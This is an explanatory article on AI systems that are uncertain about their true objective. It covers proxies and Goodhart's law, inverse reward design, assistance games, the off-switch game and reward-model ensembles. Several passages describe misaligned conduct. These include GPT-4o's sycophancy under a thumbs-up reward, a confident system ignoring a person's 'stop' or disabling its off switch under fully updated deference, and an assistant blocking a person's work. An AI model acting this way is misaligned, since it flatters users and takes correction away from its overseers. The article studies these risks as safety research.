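# Uncertainty about the true objective across levels of learning and meta-learning

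## What does it mean for a learning system to be uncertain about its objective?

A machine learning system is trained to raise or lower a score. People nearly always choose that score before training starts, and the system treats it as correct. A smaller body of research studies systems that treat the score as possibly wrong. Such a system considers several candidate objectives and uses evidence, mostly from people, to work out which is right. The objective here means whatever the system ought to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. The idea comes partly from Bayesian statistics and partly from robotics. It also applies to higher levels of learning, since a system that is unsure what people want may also be unsure how to find out and how to get better at finding out.

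### Training with a fixed score

Ordinary training needs data, a loss function and an optimiser. The loss function is a formula that gives better outputs lower scores. (Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward function, where higher scores are better.) The optimiser gradually changes the system's internal numbers to reduce the loss.

*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) uses the example of a program that recognises Mary's face. Each picture x has a correct label y, which is 1 for Mary and 0 for anyone else. A candidate rule h turns a picture into an answer h(x), and the loss l(h(x), y) is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The aim is to find the rule with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over every picture the program could be given. Nobody can compute that average, so the optimiser lowers the average over m training pictures. For yes-or-no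 tasks, the gap between the two averages shrinks roughly like √(d/m), where d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is.

This guarantee compares two averages of the same loss and doesn't show whether the loss was a good choice. Baxter's formula assigns a loss of one to every mistake, so failing to recognise Mary counts the same as mistaking a stranger for her. If the program unlocks Mary's front door, those mistakes are far from equally serious, and no number of extra pictures will reveal that.

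*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) separates two ways in which a trained system can miss what its developer wanted. The system may fail to reach the lowest possible loss, because its design cannot express the best solution, the training data are a finite sample, or the search stops early. Or the loss may differ from the developer's goal. Larger models, more data and longer training help with the first problem but not the second. The paper argues that some mismatch between loss and goal is inevitable, since human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave edge cases open. This is hard to dispute for a general assistant, whose job is to do what people want, but it goes too far for narrow tasks such as sorting, where a program can check exactly whether a list of numbers is in order.

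### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a written or learned score that stands in for the true objective and may differ from it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true, unobserved objective. A proxy that doubles every true score is therefore harmless, but one that ranks a mediocre output above the best one does harm as soon as a system searches for the highest-scoring output.

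Goodhart's law describes what such a search does. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

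This happens because an optimiser selects outputs for their extreme proxy scores. The proxy score can be treated as the true value plus an error. Among ordinary outputs, a high score is mostly a sign of high true value, but as the optimiser selects for more extreme scores, more of them are due to large errors. Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, who show for particular families of probability distributions that the effect depends on whether extreme true values or extreme errors are more common. If extreme true values are more common, optimising the proxy keeps helping. As extreme errors become the more common, the correlation between proxy and true value fades towards zero or turns negative, and if it turns negative, further optimisation lowers the true value. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a real assistant, because that would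 require a measurable version of the true objective, which we don't have.

An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented example. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, after training the model with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the clicks were a reasonable proxy because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is uncertain how much the clicks contributed. The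 checks before release had a similar weakness, since the small user trials that looked good also counted thumbs-up clicks. Some expert testers had found that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead because the metrics looked good.

### Not knowing the world and not knowing the goal

Suppose an assistant drafts letters and reports for one person. It can deliver a quick draft after 5 minutes, with one mistake on average, or a checked draft after 20 minutes, with none. The person dislikes both waiting and mistakes, and would wait up to w extra minutes to avoid one mistake. The quick draft is then as bad as waiting 5 + w minutes for a draft with no mistakes, so it is better than the checked draft if w is below 15 and worse if w is above 15.

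The assistant can be uncertain about the world, such as whether checking will take 30 minutes today or whether this draft contains four mistakes. It can resolve that uncertainty by keeping records of minutes and mistakes, but those records don't help when it is uncertain about w. After a thousand drafts, it could know the error rate precisely and still deliver the wrong kind of draft every time.

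Most technical work on uncertainty in AI concerns the world. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 core papers on language models and the agents built from them, which plan, call tools and act over many steps. Researchers in this field mainly estimate the probability that an answer is right or that a whole run of actions will succeed. They often split the uncertainty into a part that more data would remove and a part that would remain. In both cases, somebody has already decided what counts as success. An agent that stops to ask its user for clarification comes closer to being uncertain about the objective.

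Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, expresses uncertainty about the objective in simple statements such as "we're 70% sure that A is better". His remark about self-driving cars is similar to the drafting example. He thought the trolley problem, in which a car must choose whom to hit, had drawn too much attention, and that a more fruitful question was how cars should trade time saved by aggressive driving against the risk of accidents. Better cameras can help determine whether the shape ahead is a cyclist, which is a question about the world, but not how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which is a question about the objective.

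In formal models, a person usually has the information the system lacks. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot tries to maximise a person's utility, a number that records how much the person prefers each outcome. The person knows the utility of the action in question, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the absence of uncertainty as the case where such a distribution puts all its probability on a single value, which in that paper's game is the correct one. A conventionally trained system is in a worse position, because its designers have in effect put all the probability on one objective, which may be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) traces a machine's incentive to accept correction to its uncertainty about what it should maximise.

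### Learning from a choice

The standard way to handle such uncertainty is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as data arrive. The prior is the set of probabilities before seeing the data, and the posterior is the set afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the data.

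Suppose the assistant considers just two hypotheses. Either the person puts speed first (w = 5) or the person puts care first (w = 30), and the prior gives each a probability of one half. The person now sees both options and picks the checked draft. People are not perfectly consistent, so the assistant assumes that a care-first person would pick it 80% of the time and a speed-first person 30% of the time. The posterior probability of "care first" is

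(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

A second choice of the same kind raises it to about 0.88. But updating only redistributes probability among the hypotheses on the list. If the person's true w is 12, neither hypothesis is right, and observing more choices won't add the correct one. Baxter's Bayesian model explicitly assumes that the truth is among the candidates from the start.

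The figures of 80% and 30% are also assumptions. They make up a feedback model, which links what people want to the choices, labels or instructions they give. Under a different feedback model, the same choice could be stronger or weaker evidence of what the person wants. If the person tends to click whatever appears at the top of the screen, the right figures might be 55% and 45%, and one choice would then raise the probability of "care first" only from 0.50 to 0.55.

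*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) sets out this approach for robots, which at the time took their reward function as given. It treats human actions as observations of a hidden reward function and notes that the robot needs an observation model (another name for a feedback model) to interpret them. Physical corrections, comparisons, orders and a designer's attempt to write down the reward function all count as evidence. On this view, a system can give the written function a lot of weight as evidence of what the designer wanted without treating it as definitive.

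### Learning to learn

An assistant with many users can use what it learned from earlier users to learn about each new one. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means using experience with many tasks to improve how a system learns new ones. Baxter models it with an environment of related tasks, such as recognising each of many handwritten characters. The learner sees examples from several tasks and looks for something useful to all of them. For instance, a step that straightens slightly rotated characters makes every later character easier to learn.

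A meta-learning procedure needs its own score, the outer objective, to evaluate what it has learned. In one of Baxter's models, the procedure learns a set of candidate rules. The set's score is the loss of its best rule for each task, averaged over all the tasks the environment might produce. A good set therefore contains a good rule for nearly every task. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same two-layer arrangement in business. Bankruptcy is a slow and wasteful way to learn, but it reflects real success or failure, and it constrains the faster and possibly misguided measures that managers use from day to day.

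For the drafting assistant, meta-learning could mean studying 200 earlier users, finding that most had a w between 10 and 40, and using that as the prior for user 201. (Statisticians do this with hierarchical Bayesian models, treating the prior as unknown and inferring it.) Learning to learn does not by itself make a system uncertain about its objective. Baxter's outer objective averages the ordinary loss l, which his model takes as fixed. If l is a poor proxy, a system that meta-learns with it will learn to optimize the wrong thing sooner.

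### The levels

It helps to number the places where an assistant can be wrong.

| Level | What belongs there | In the drafting example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outputs | Handing over a quick draft or a checked one |
| 1 | The objective that scores the outputs | The person's trade-off between speed and care, w |
| 2 | The method for learning the objective from feedback | The figures of 80% and 30%, which turn a choice into evidence about w |
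| 3 | The method for learning that method | How the assistant finds out that those figures are wrong, and corrects them |

An error at level 2 can be worse than ignorance. Suppose a care-first person has a week of tight deadlines and picks the quick draft three times in a row. The assistant assumes that a care-first person picks the quick draft on 20% of occasions and a speed-first person on 70%. Starting from even odds, it assigns a 98% probability to the person putting speed first after three quick choices. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more quick choices under deadline would raise that probability further. But its figures don't reflect that hurried choices are weak evidence about w. A level 3 method could provide that information, for example by comparing what many users chose in a hurry with what they later said they would have preferred.

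In the ChatGPT case, the model's replies were at level 0 and what users really wanted was at level 1. Treating a thumbs-up as a sign of a good reply was a level 2 assumption. OpenAI later wrote that it was the company's responsibility to "interpret that feedback correctly", which was level 2 work that its staff had to do by hand.

The numbering could go on past 3, and the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that each step up leaves a new specification problem behind it. (Demski counts from one, so that learning how to learn values is third-level there and level 2 here.)

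Anyone building such an assistant therefore faces three questions. How should it represent its uncertainty about w, and about how it interprets people's choices, in a form it can act on? Does learning to learn from other users and tasks reduce that uncertainty, or can it leave the assistant confident and wrong? Must a person still specify something by hand at some level, such as a list of hypotheses, a feedback model or an outer objective, before any learning can start?

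## How can a system represent that uncertainty and act on it?

The drafting assistant had two values of w to choose between. A robot has far more candidates to consider, because a reward function can assign a different number to every situation the robot might reach. Researchers mostly keep the same Bayesian method and spread the probability over whole reward functions. Acting on those probabilities is difficult, because a system that only maximises expected reward can be very uncertain about its objective and still behave exactly as if it were certain.

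### Probabilities over reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is pursuing it. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one answer. In their example, an expert keeps choosing an action that leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two other states 30% of the time. The expert may value that state or either of the others, and some such ties survive any amount of data. They therefore compute a probability for every reward function R:

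P(R | behaviour) = (1/Z) × exp(α × Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, and the sum runs over each observed state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert took there. Q* is the total reward the expert would collect by taking that action and then acting as well as possible, if R were the true reward function. Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. At α = 0 the actions carry no information, while a large α means assuming that every action was nearly the best available.

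The same assumption, applied to a single choice, gives the drafting assistant a feedback model. The quick draft has a reward of −(5 + w) and the checked draft −20, so the probability of picking the checked draft is 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w − 15))). The value set for α determines how quickly the assistant becomes confident about the person's priority. If α is 0.092, a care-first person (w = 30) picks the checked draft 80% of the time and a speed-first person (w = 5) 28% of the time, close to the 80% and 30% assumed earlier. If α is 0.3, those probabilities become 99% and 5%, and a single choice of the checked draft raises the probability of "care first" from 0.50 to 0.95.

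Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts that acted well but not perfectly. The method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm that returned a single reward function. This was a fairly easy test because the simulated experts were trying to maximise reward, as the method assumes.

Some choices reveal much more about a person's preferences than others. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell study yes-or-no decisions by people who are unsure of the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If treating a healthy patient has a loss of c and missing a heart attack has a loss of 1 − c, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer can narrow down c by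 watching which doubtful cases the doctor treats. Estimating c to within ε takes roughly 1/(dε) decisions, where d measures how often cases fall near the threshold. If every test result were conclusive, all competent doctors would make the same decisions, and the observer would learn nothing about c.

### A written reward function as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as one more observation of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and her reward function has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it.

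The feedback model assumes that Alice chose a function that works well where she tested it:

P(written w̃ | true w) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment)

Here w̃ and w are lists of weights, one for each terrain feature, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. On a map without lava, a lava weight of 0 and a lava weight of −100 lead to the same route. The function Alice wrote therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either weight, and the posterior stays wide for lava while it narrows for grass and dirt. A robot that takes the function literally, with the same information, treats the missing penalty as proof that Alice doesn't mind lava.

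Exact calculation is impractical because it requires comparing Alice's function with every other function she could have written and solving a planning problem for each. One of the paper's approximations is to compute how a robot would behave in the training environment under w̃, then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

### Averaging makes the uncertainty disappear

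The value of a plan is the expected sum of the rewards along the way, so it is linear in the reward function. If a system has a posterior P(R) and evaluates a plan π, then

Σ P(R) × V(π, R) = V(π, R̄), where R̄(s) = Σ P(R) × R(s).

The plan with the highest expected reward under the posterior is therefore the best plan for a single reward function, the average R̄. Ramachandran and Amir prove this for their setting, and the result makes their method easier to run, because the system only has to plan once. But it also means that a system with a wide posterior acts just like one that is certain of R̄.

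A system might have two actions, A and B, and two candidate reward functions, R1 and R2. Action A yields 10 under R1 and −30 under R2, while action B yields 4 under both. If p is the probability that R1 is correct, the average reward of A is 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30, which is higher than 4 when p is above 0.85. At p = 0.9, A averages 6, so a system that maximizes average reward chooses A despite the 10% chance of −30, just as it would if it were certain that A yielded 6.

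This equivalence assumes that the system can learn nothing more before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* points out that the assumption fails once a person can object. If the system asks a question that lowers its reward by 1 and reveals the true reward function, it then takes A under R1 and B under R2, for an expected reward of 10p + 4(1 − p) − 1 = 6p + 3.

| p | Take A | Take B | Ask first | Best choice |
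|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −26 | 4 | 3.6 | B |
| 0.50 | −10 | 4 | 6 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 6 | 4 | 8.4 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 9.2 | 4 | 8.88 | A |

Asking beats B when 6p + 3 > 4, which means p is above 1/6. It beats A when 6p + 3 > 40p − 30, which means p is below 33/34, or about 0.97. Between those values, the system asks because the expected benefit of knowing the answer before it chooses is greater than the payoff it loses by asking. Above 33/34, it chooses A without asking, even though it still assigns some probability to a loss of 30.

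### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game with a set of states, a set of actions for each player and a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot starts with a prior over θ, which describes what the person wants, and learns about it from what the person does. The robot's goal is to help the person, so if it learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get them coffee rather than wanting coffee itself.

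Their office-supplies example shows how the shared reward changes the person's behaviour too. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. At θ = 0.49 the person slightly prefers staples, since two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, because the robot then infers that the preference is nearly even and makes 50 of each.

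An observer who assumes that people always take the immediately best action would misread a demonstration chosen to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested such demonstrations with a simulated robot on a grid, using 500 random reward functions. The robot behaved better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after ones that simply collected the most reward. They also found that the robot learns most when it assumes its teacher's behaviour is somewhat noisy, between perfect and random.

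An optimal robot needs only the current state and its posterior over θ, not the whole history, but computing the best behaviour is still hard. Once the person has finished demonstrating and no more evidence can arrive, the robot maximises expected reward under its posterior. If a demonstration of two staples leaves it believing that θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1/3, it acts as though θ were 1/6.

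### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a small assistance game about accepting correction. A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action's utility to the person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. A rational person approves the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Compared with the robot's next best option, proposing gains

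Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. If the person approves, the action was good, and if the person presses the switch, the robot has avoided doing harm.

The same result follows from the two-action example if we treat B as switching off. Compared with B, action A is worth 6 under R1 and −34 under R2, so Δ is the smaller of 6p and 34(1 − p). In the off-switch game, consulting the person doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot defers at every p strictly between 0 and 1. If consulting reduces the reward by 1, the robot defers only when both 6p and 34(1 − p) are above 1, which means p is between 1/6 and 33/34, as before.

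Human error also reduces the robot's incentive to defer. If the person gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time and the robot has to obey it, the robot stops deferring at p ≈ 0.98 even when deferring has no other drawback. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be a bad idea.

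In the paper's simulations, a designer can strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, and exaggerating the uncertainty makes that value fall faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

The paper also acknowledges that its analysis is seriously limited because the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Even if people know more about an AI's goal than it does, the AI may do better by observing them to learn the goal than by letting them shut it down. Once it has updated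 on everything it can observe, it has no further reason to defer.

This can happen quickly in the two-action system. If p starts at 0.5 and each choice the system observes is 80% likely under R1 and 30% likely under R2, then after four choices that favour R1, p is 0.98 and the system stops asking. After six, p is 0.997. If the person then shouts "stop", and the system treats such objections as right nine times in ten, p falls only to 0.976. That is still above 33/34 (about 0.971), so the system carries on.

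Whether that is a failure depends on the assumptions behind the number. If the list of reward functions and the feedback model are right, the system is correct to carry on about 98% of the time, and obeying would on average leave the person worse off. One reply to the objection is that it is unreasonable to expect a system that has learned what people want to keep acting as if it hadn't.

The reply doesn't help if the assumptions are wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which discusses the dispute between Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but nothing it learns about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

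A better reply is to make the system uncertain about its feedback model as well. Suppose it gives a 5% prior probability to the hypothesis that the person always clicks the option at the top of the screen, which was the one favouring R1 all six times. Six identical choices are exactly what this hypothesis predicts, so its probability rises to 29%. The system's overall p is then about 0.86 instead of 0.997, so it goes back to asking. More choices of the same kind would push p towards 0.5. Uncertainty at level 2 (in the numbering used earlier) has kept the system correctable at level 1.

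But someone has to include that hypothesis, and the next unforeseen bias will need another hypothesis. The objection seems right that uncertainty about the objective can't make up for a bad list of hypotheses or a bad feedback model. Such uncertainty can still be useful, though, because a system has good reason to accept correction while it has a lot left to learn.

### Acting cautiously

When nobody is available to answer questions, a system can avoid actions that might turn out very badly. The simplest way is to judge each action by the lowest reward it could get under any plausible reward function. In the example, that reward is −30 for A, 4 for B and 3 for asking. A system that follows this rule therefore takes B at every p below 1, and it never asks, because asking can only lower its worst-case reward.

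Adding 100 to every reward under R2 changes the supposedly cautious system's choice, even though it doesn't change which action is best under R2. A is then worth 10 under R1 and 70 under R2, while B is worth 4 and 104. The worst case is now 10 for A and 4 for B, so the system takes A. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant raises both averages equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same problem in inverse reward design and concluded that a worst-case planner needs a reference point, such as the robot's starting state or its typical behaviour in training. Of the reference points they compared, typical training behaviour worked best, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

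They then tested the whole method in Alice's world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the more realistic version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. Alice's reward function was fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares, so its value for lava was arbitrary. The robot sampled reward functions from its posterior and chose the route with the best worst case, with the worst case taken separately at each step. It entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's function literally. When Alice instead defined rewards on the output of a terrain classifier, both robots did worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the reward function was applied.

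The cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. It also depends on the true reward function being close to one of its candidates. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions, are another form of caution.)

### Ensembles of reward models

Language models can give too many possible answers for anyone to compute a full posterior over reward functions. Developers usually train a reward model, a neural network that learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them, and then train the language model to get high scores. If they train several reward models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, the disagreement among the models gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

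Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k scores R₁, …, R_k for the same answer:

- Mean: (1/k) × Σ Rᵢ
- Worst case: the lowest Rᵢ
- Variance-penalised: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

If five models score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the mean is 2, the worst case is −2, and the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 0. The cautious rules therefore mark down an answer that most of the models score highly if one model scores it much lower.

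Human judgements are expensive, so the experiment used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "true" objective. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller models on those labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised a language model in two ways, by picking the best of up to 12,500 answers and by reinforcement learning.

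With best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final true score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, the true score never started to fall as optimisation continued, but under the plain mean it did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent this fall. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

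These results looked like a near-solution, but the five models all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much the shared pretraining mattered. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the summarisation and dialogue tasks.

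More varied ensembles did better. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model. With the largest of the three reward model sizes, the rate was 85.3% for an average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

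Even the varied ensembles shared errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, against about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. The reward models all gave these changes higher scores. If five models all score a pointless list 3, the mean is 3, the worst case is 3 and the variance is 0, so there is no penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to answers far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, especially after a lot of optimisation.

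Ensembles also require extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises this objection and seeks a less demanding uncertainty estimate that works with any trained reward model. The 2023 rules nevertheless remained in use, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes ensembles with the same worst-case and variance-penalised scores. Neither rule can detect an error that every model in the ensemble shares.

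### Seeking out the unknown

Uncertainty can also be a reason to explore. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) trains a robot from examples of success, such as pictures of a finished task. A classifier estimates whether each state is a success, and that estimate becomes the reward. An ordinary classifier soon gives almost every unsuccessful state a reward near zero, so the reward doesn't guide the robot toward success.

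MURAL fits the classifier twice for each state s, once with s added to the data as a success and once with s added as a failure. If a is the probability of success in the first fit and b is the probability of failure in the second, the reward is a / (a + b). Near many recorded failures, a is small, so the reward is low. In unexplored states, a and b are both close to 1, so the reward is about one half. If the classifier treated every state separately, a state with n recorded failures would get a reward of 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 for a new state and 1/12 after ten failures. Fitting a network twice for every state would be far too slow, so MURAL uses meta-learning to speed up the fits.

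This is almost the opposite of what Alice's robot does. MURAL would give a robot about half the maximum reward for stepping into its first lava square. That is sensible in a simulator or with a robot arm that can try again, but dangerous where the first mistake is permanent. Choosing between the two approaches requires knowing how bad mistakes would be, as well as the posterior.

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, make the exchange explicit. Their system chooses the next experiment or question x that maximises

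β × (information expected from x) − (expected regret from x).

Regret is the shortfall from a good outcome, and β is how much regret the system will accept for each unit of information. In one set of experiments, the system knew its goal, and choosing measurements this way cut the risk in later decisions by up to 39% compared with a greedy method. In a search for active drugs, it found an average of 9.75 new families of compounds, compared with 2.00 for greedy search. The closest case to an unknown objective is a set of design problems, including vehicle safety. There, the system had to learn both what each design would do and how much people would value the result. It used one rule for both, whereas earlier methods switched between separate stages.

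A bonus for information would make the two-action system keep asking for longer. But as p approaches 1, asking provides almost no new information, so with any fixed β the system eventually stops. The bonus delays fully updated deference but doesn't prevent it.

### Scaling up assistance games

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier research had used about ten or fewer. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The assistant can't see the plan and has to infer it from the person's actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

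PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly taught the assistant to do nothing. Early in training its guesses were usually wrong, and its reward signal was very noisy because the shared reward also depended on the person's actions. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

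AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network uses the history to estimate the probability of each type of block at each location and to predict what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, uses both predictions to try out sequences of actions. The system therefore works with 1,100 small probability distributions instead of an impossibly long list of 10^400 houses. The averaging result helps here because the reward adds up block by block. If a placement is correct with probability q, its expected immediate reward is 2q − 1, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

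On houses it had not seen in training, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the structure and reduced the number of actions a simulated person took from 200 to 158. The best PPO version built 7%. In a separate comparison, an assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% and saved the simulated person about 4 actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65.

The researchers then tried it with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They especially liked how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of that row.

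This is good evidence that a system can act on uncertainty over an enormous set of goals, but the setup made the task easier. The training and test goals came from the same collection of houses, and the score measured exactly what the person was trying to build. Training also depended on a simulated person. The researchers compared eight models of human behavior for this role, some based on only 18 recorded sessions with five people. The models that assumed near-optimal building predicted real people badly, and the researchers chose one that combined imitation with planning. In the terms used earlier, the assistant learned the level 1 objective, but its designers decided level 2.

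Laidlaw and colleagues propose doing the same for chatbots. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would get no reward for fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. It would learn which task the user had in mind, but developers would still have to supply the collection of tasks, the simulated user and the judge.

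## What does feedback leave undetermined about the objective?

AssistanceZero learned what a simulated person was building, but its designers had already decided how people's actions reflect their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system can't determine both people's goals and how their actions reflect them from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

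### Three explanations for one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which contains the person's skills, habits and biases. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation, so it is a feedback model for behaviour. An observer has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. In the paper, the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer can't help.

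Suppose the person who uses the drafting assistant always takes the checked draft and never the quick one. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for checked | Reward for quick | Predicted choice | Draft the person would be better off with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Checked | Checked |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Checked | Quick |
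| Habit: always takes the checked draft | 0 | 0 | Checked | Either |

If the assistant starts with a probability of one third for each pair, those probabilities are unchanged after a thousand choices, because all three pairs predicted every choice with certainty. The average reward for the checked draft is then (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, the same as for the quick draft, so the assistant can predict the person perfectly but has no reason to prefer either draft. If it starts out 98% sure that the person is rational, it stays 98% sure, and that confidence comes entirely from the prior.

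Random slips in a person's choices don't show which objective the person has. Under the formula used earlier, a care-first person (w = 30) with α = 0.092 takes the checked draft 80% of the time. So does a person who doesn't mind mistakes at all (w = 0) and has α = −0.092, meaning they tend to choose the option they consider worse.

In general, behaviour rules out no reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward). They show that whatever plan the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

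### Why simplicity doesn't help

Hardly anyone would take the anti-rational explanation seriously. In other machine learning problems where endless explanations fit the data, researchers usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that this preference doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

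1. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy once a program runs the planner on the reward function. That takes very little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a pair of the wrong kind. One such pair is the habit planner with zero reward. Another is a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. Reversing the signs of both parts gives a third. All three are close to the minimum length.
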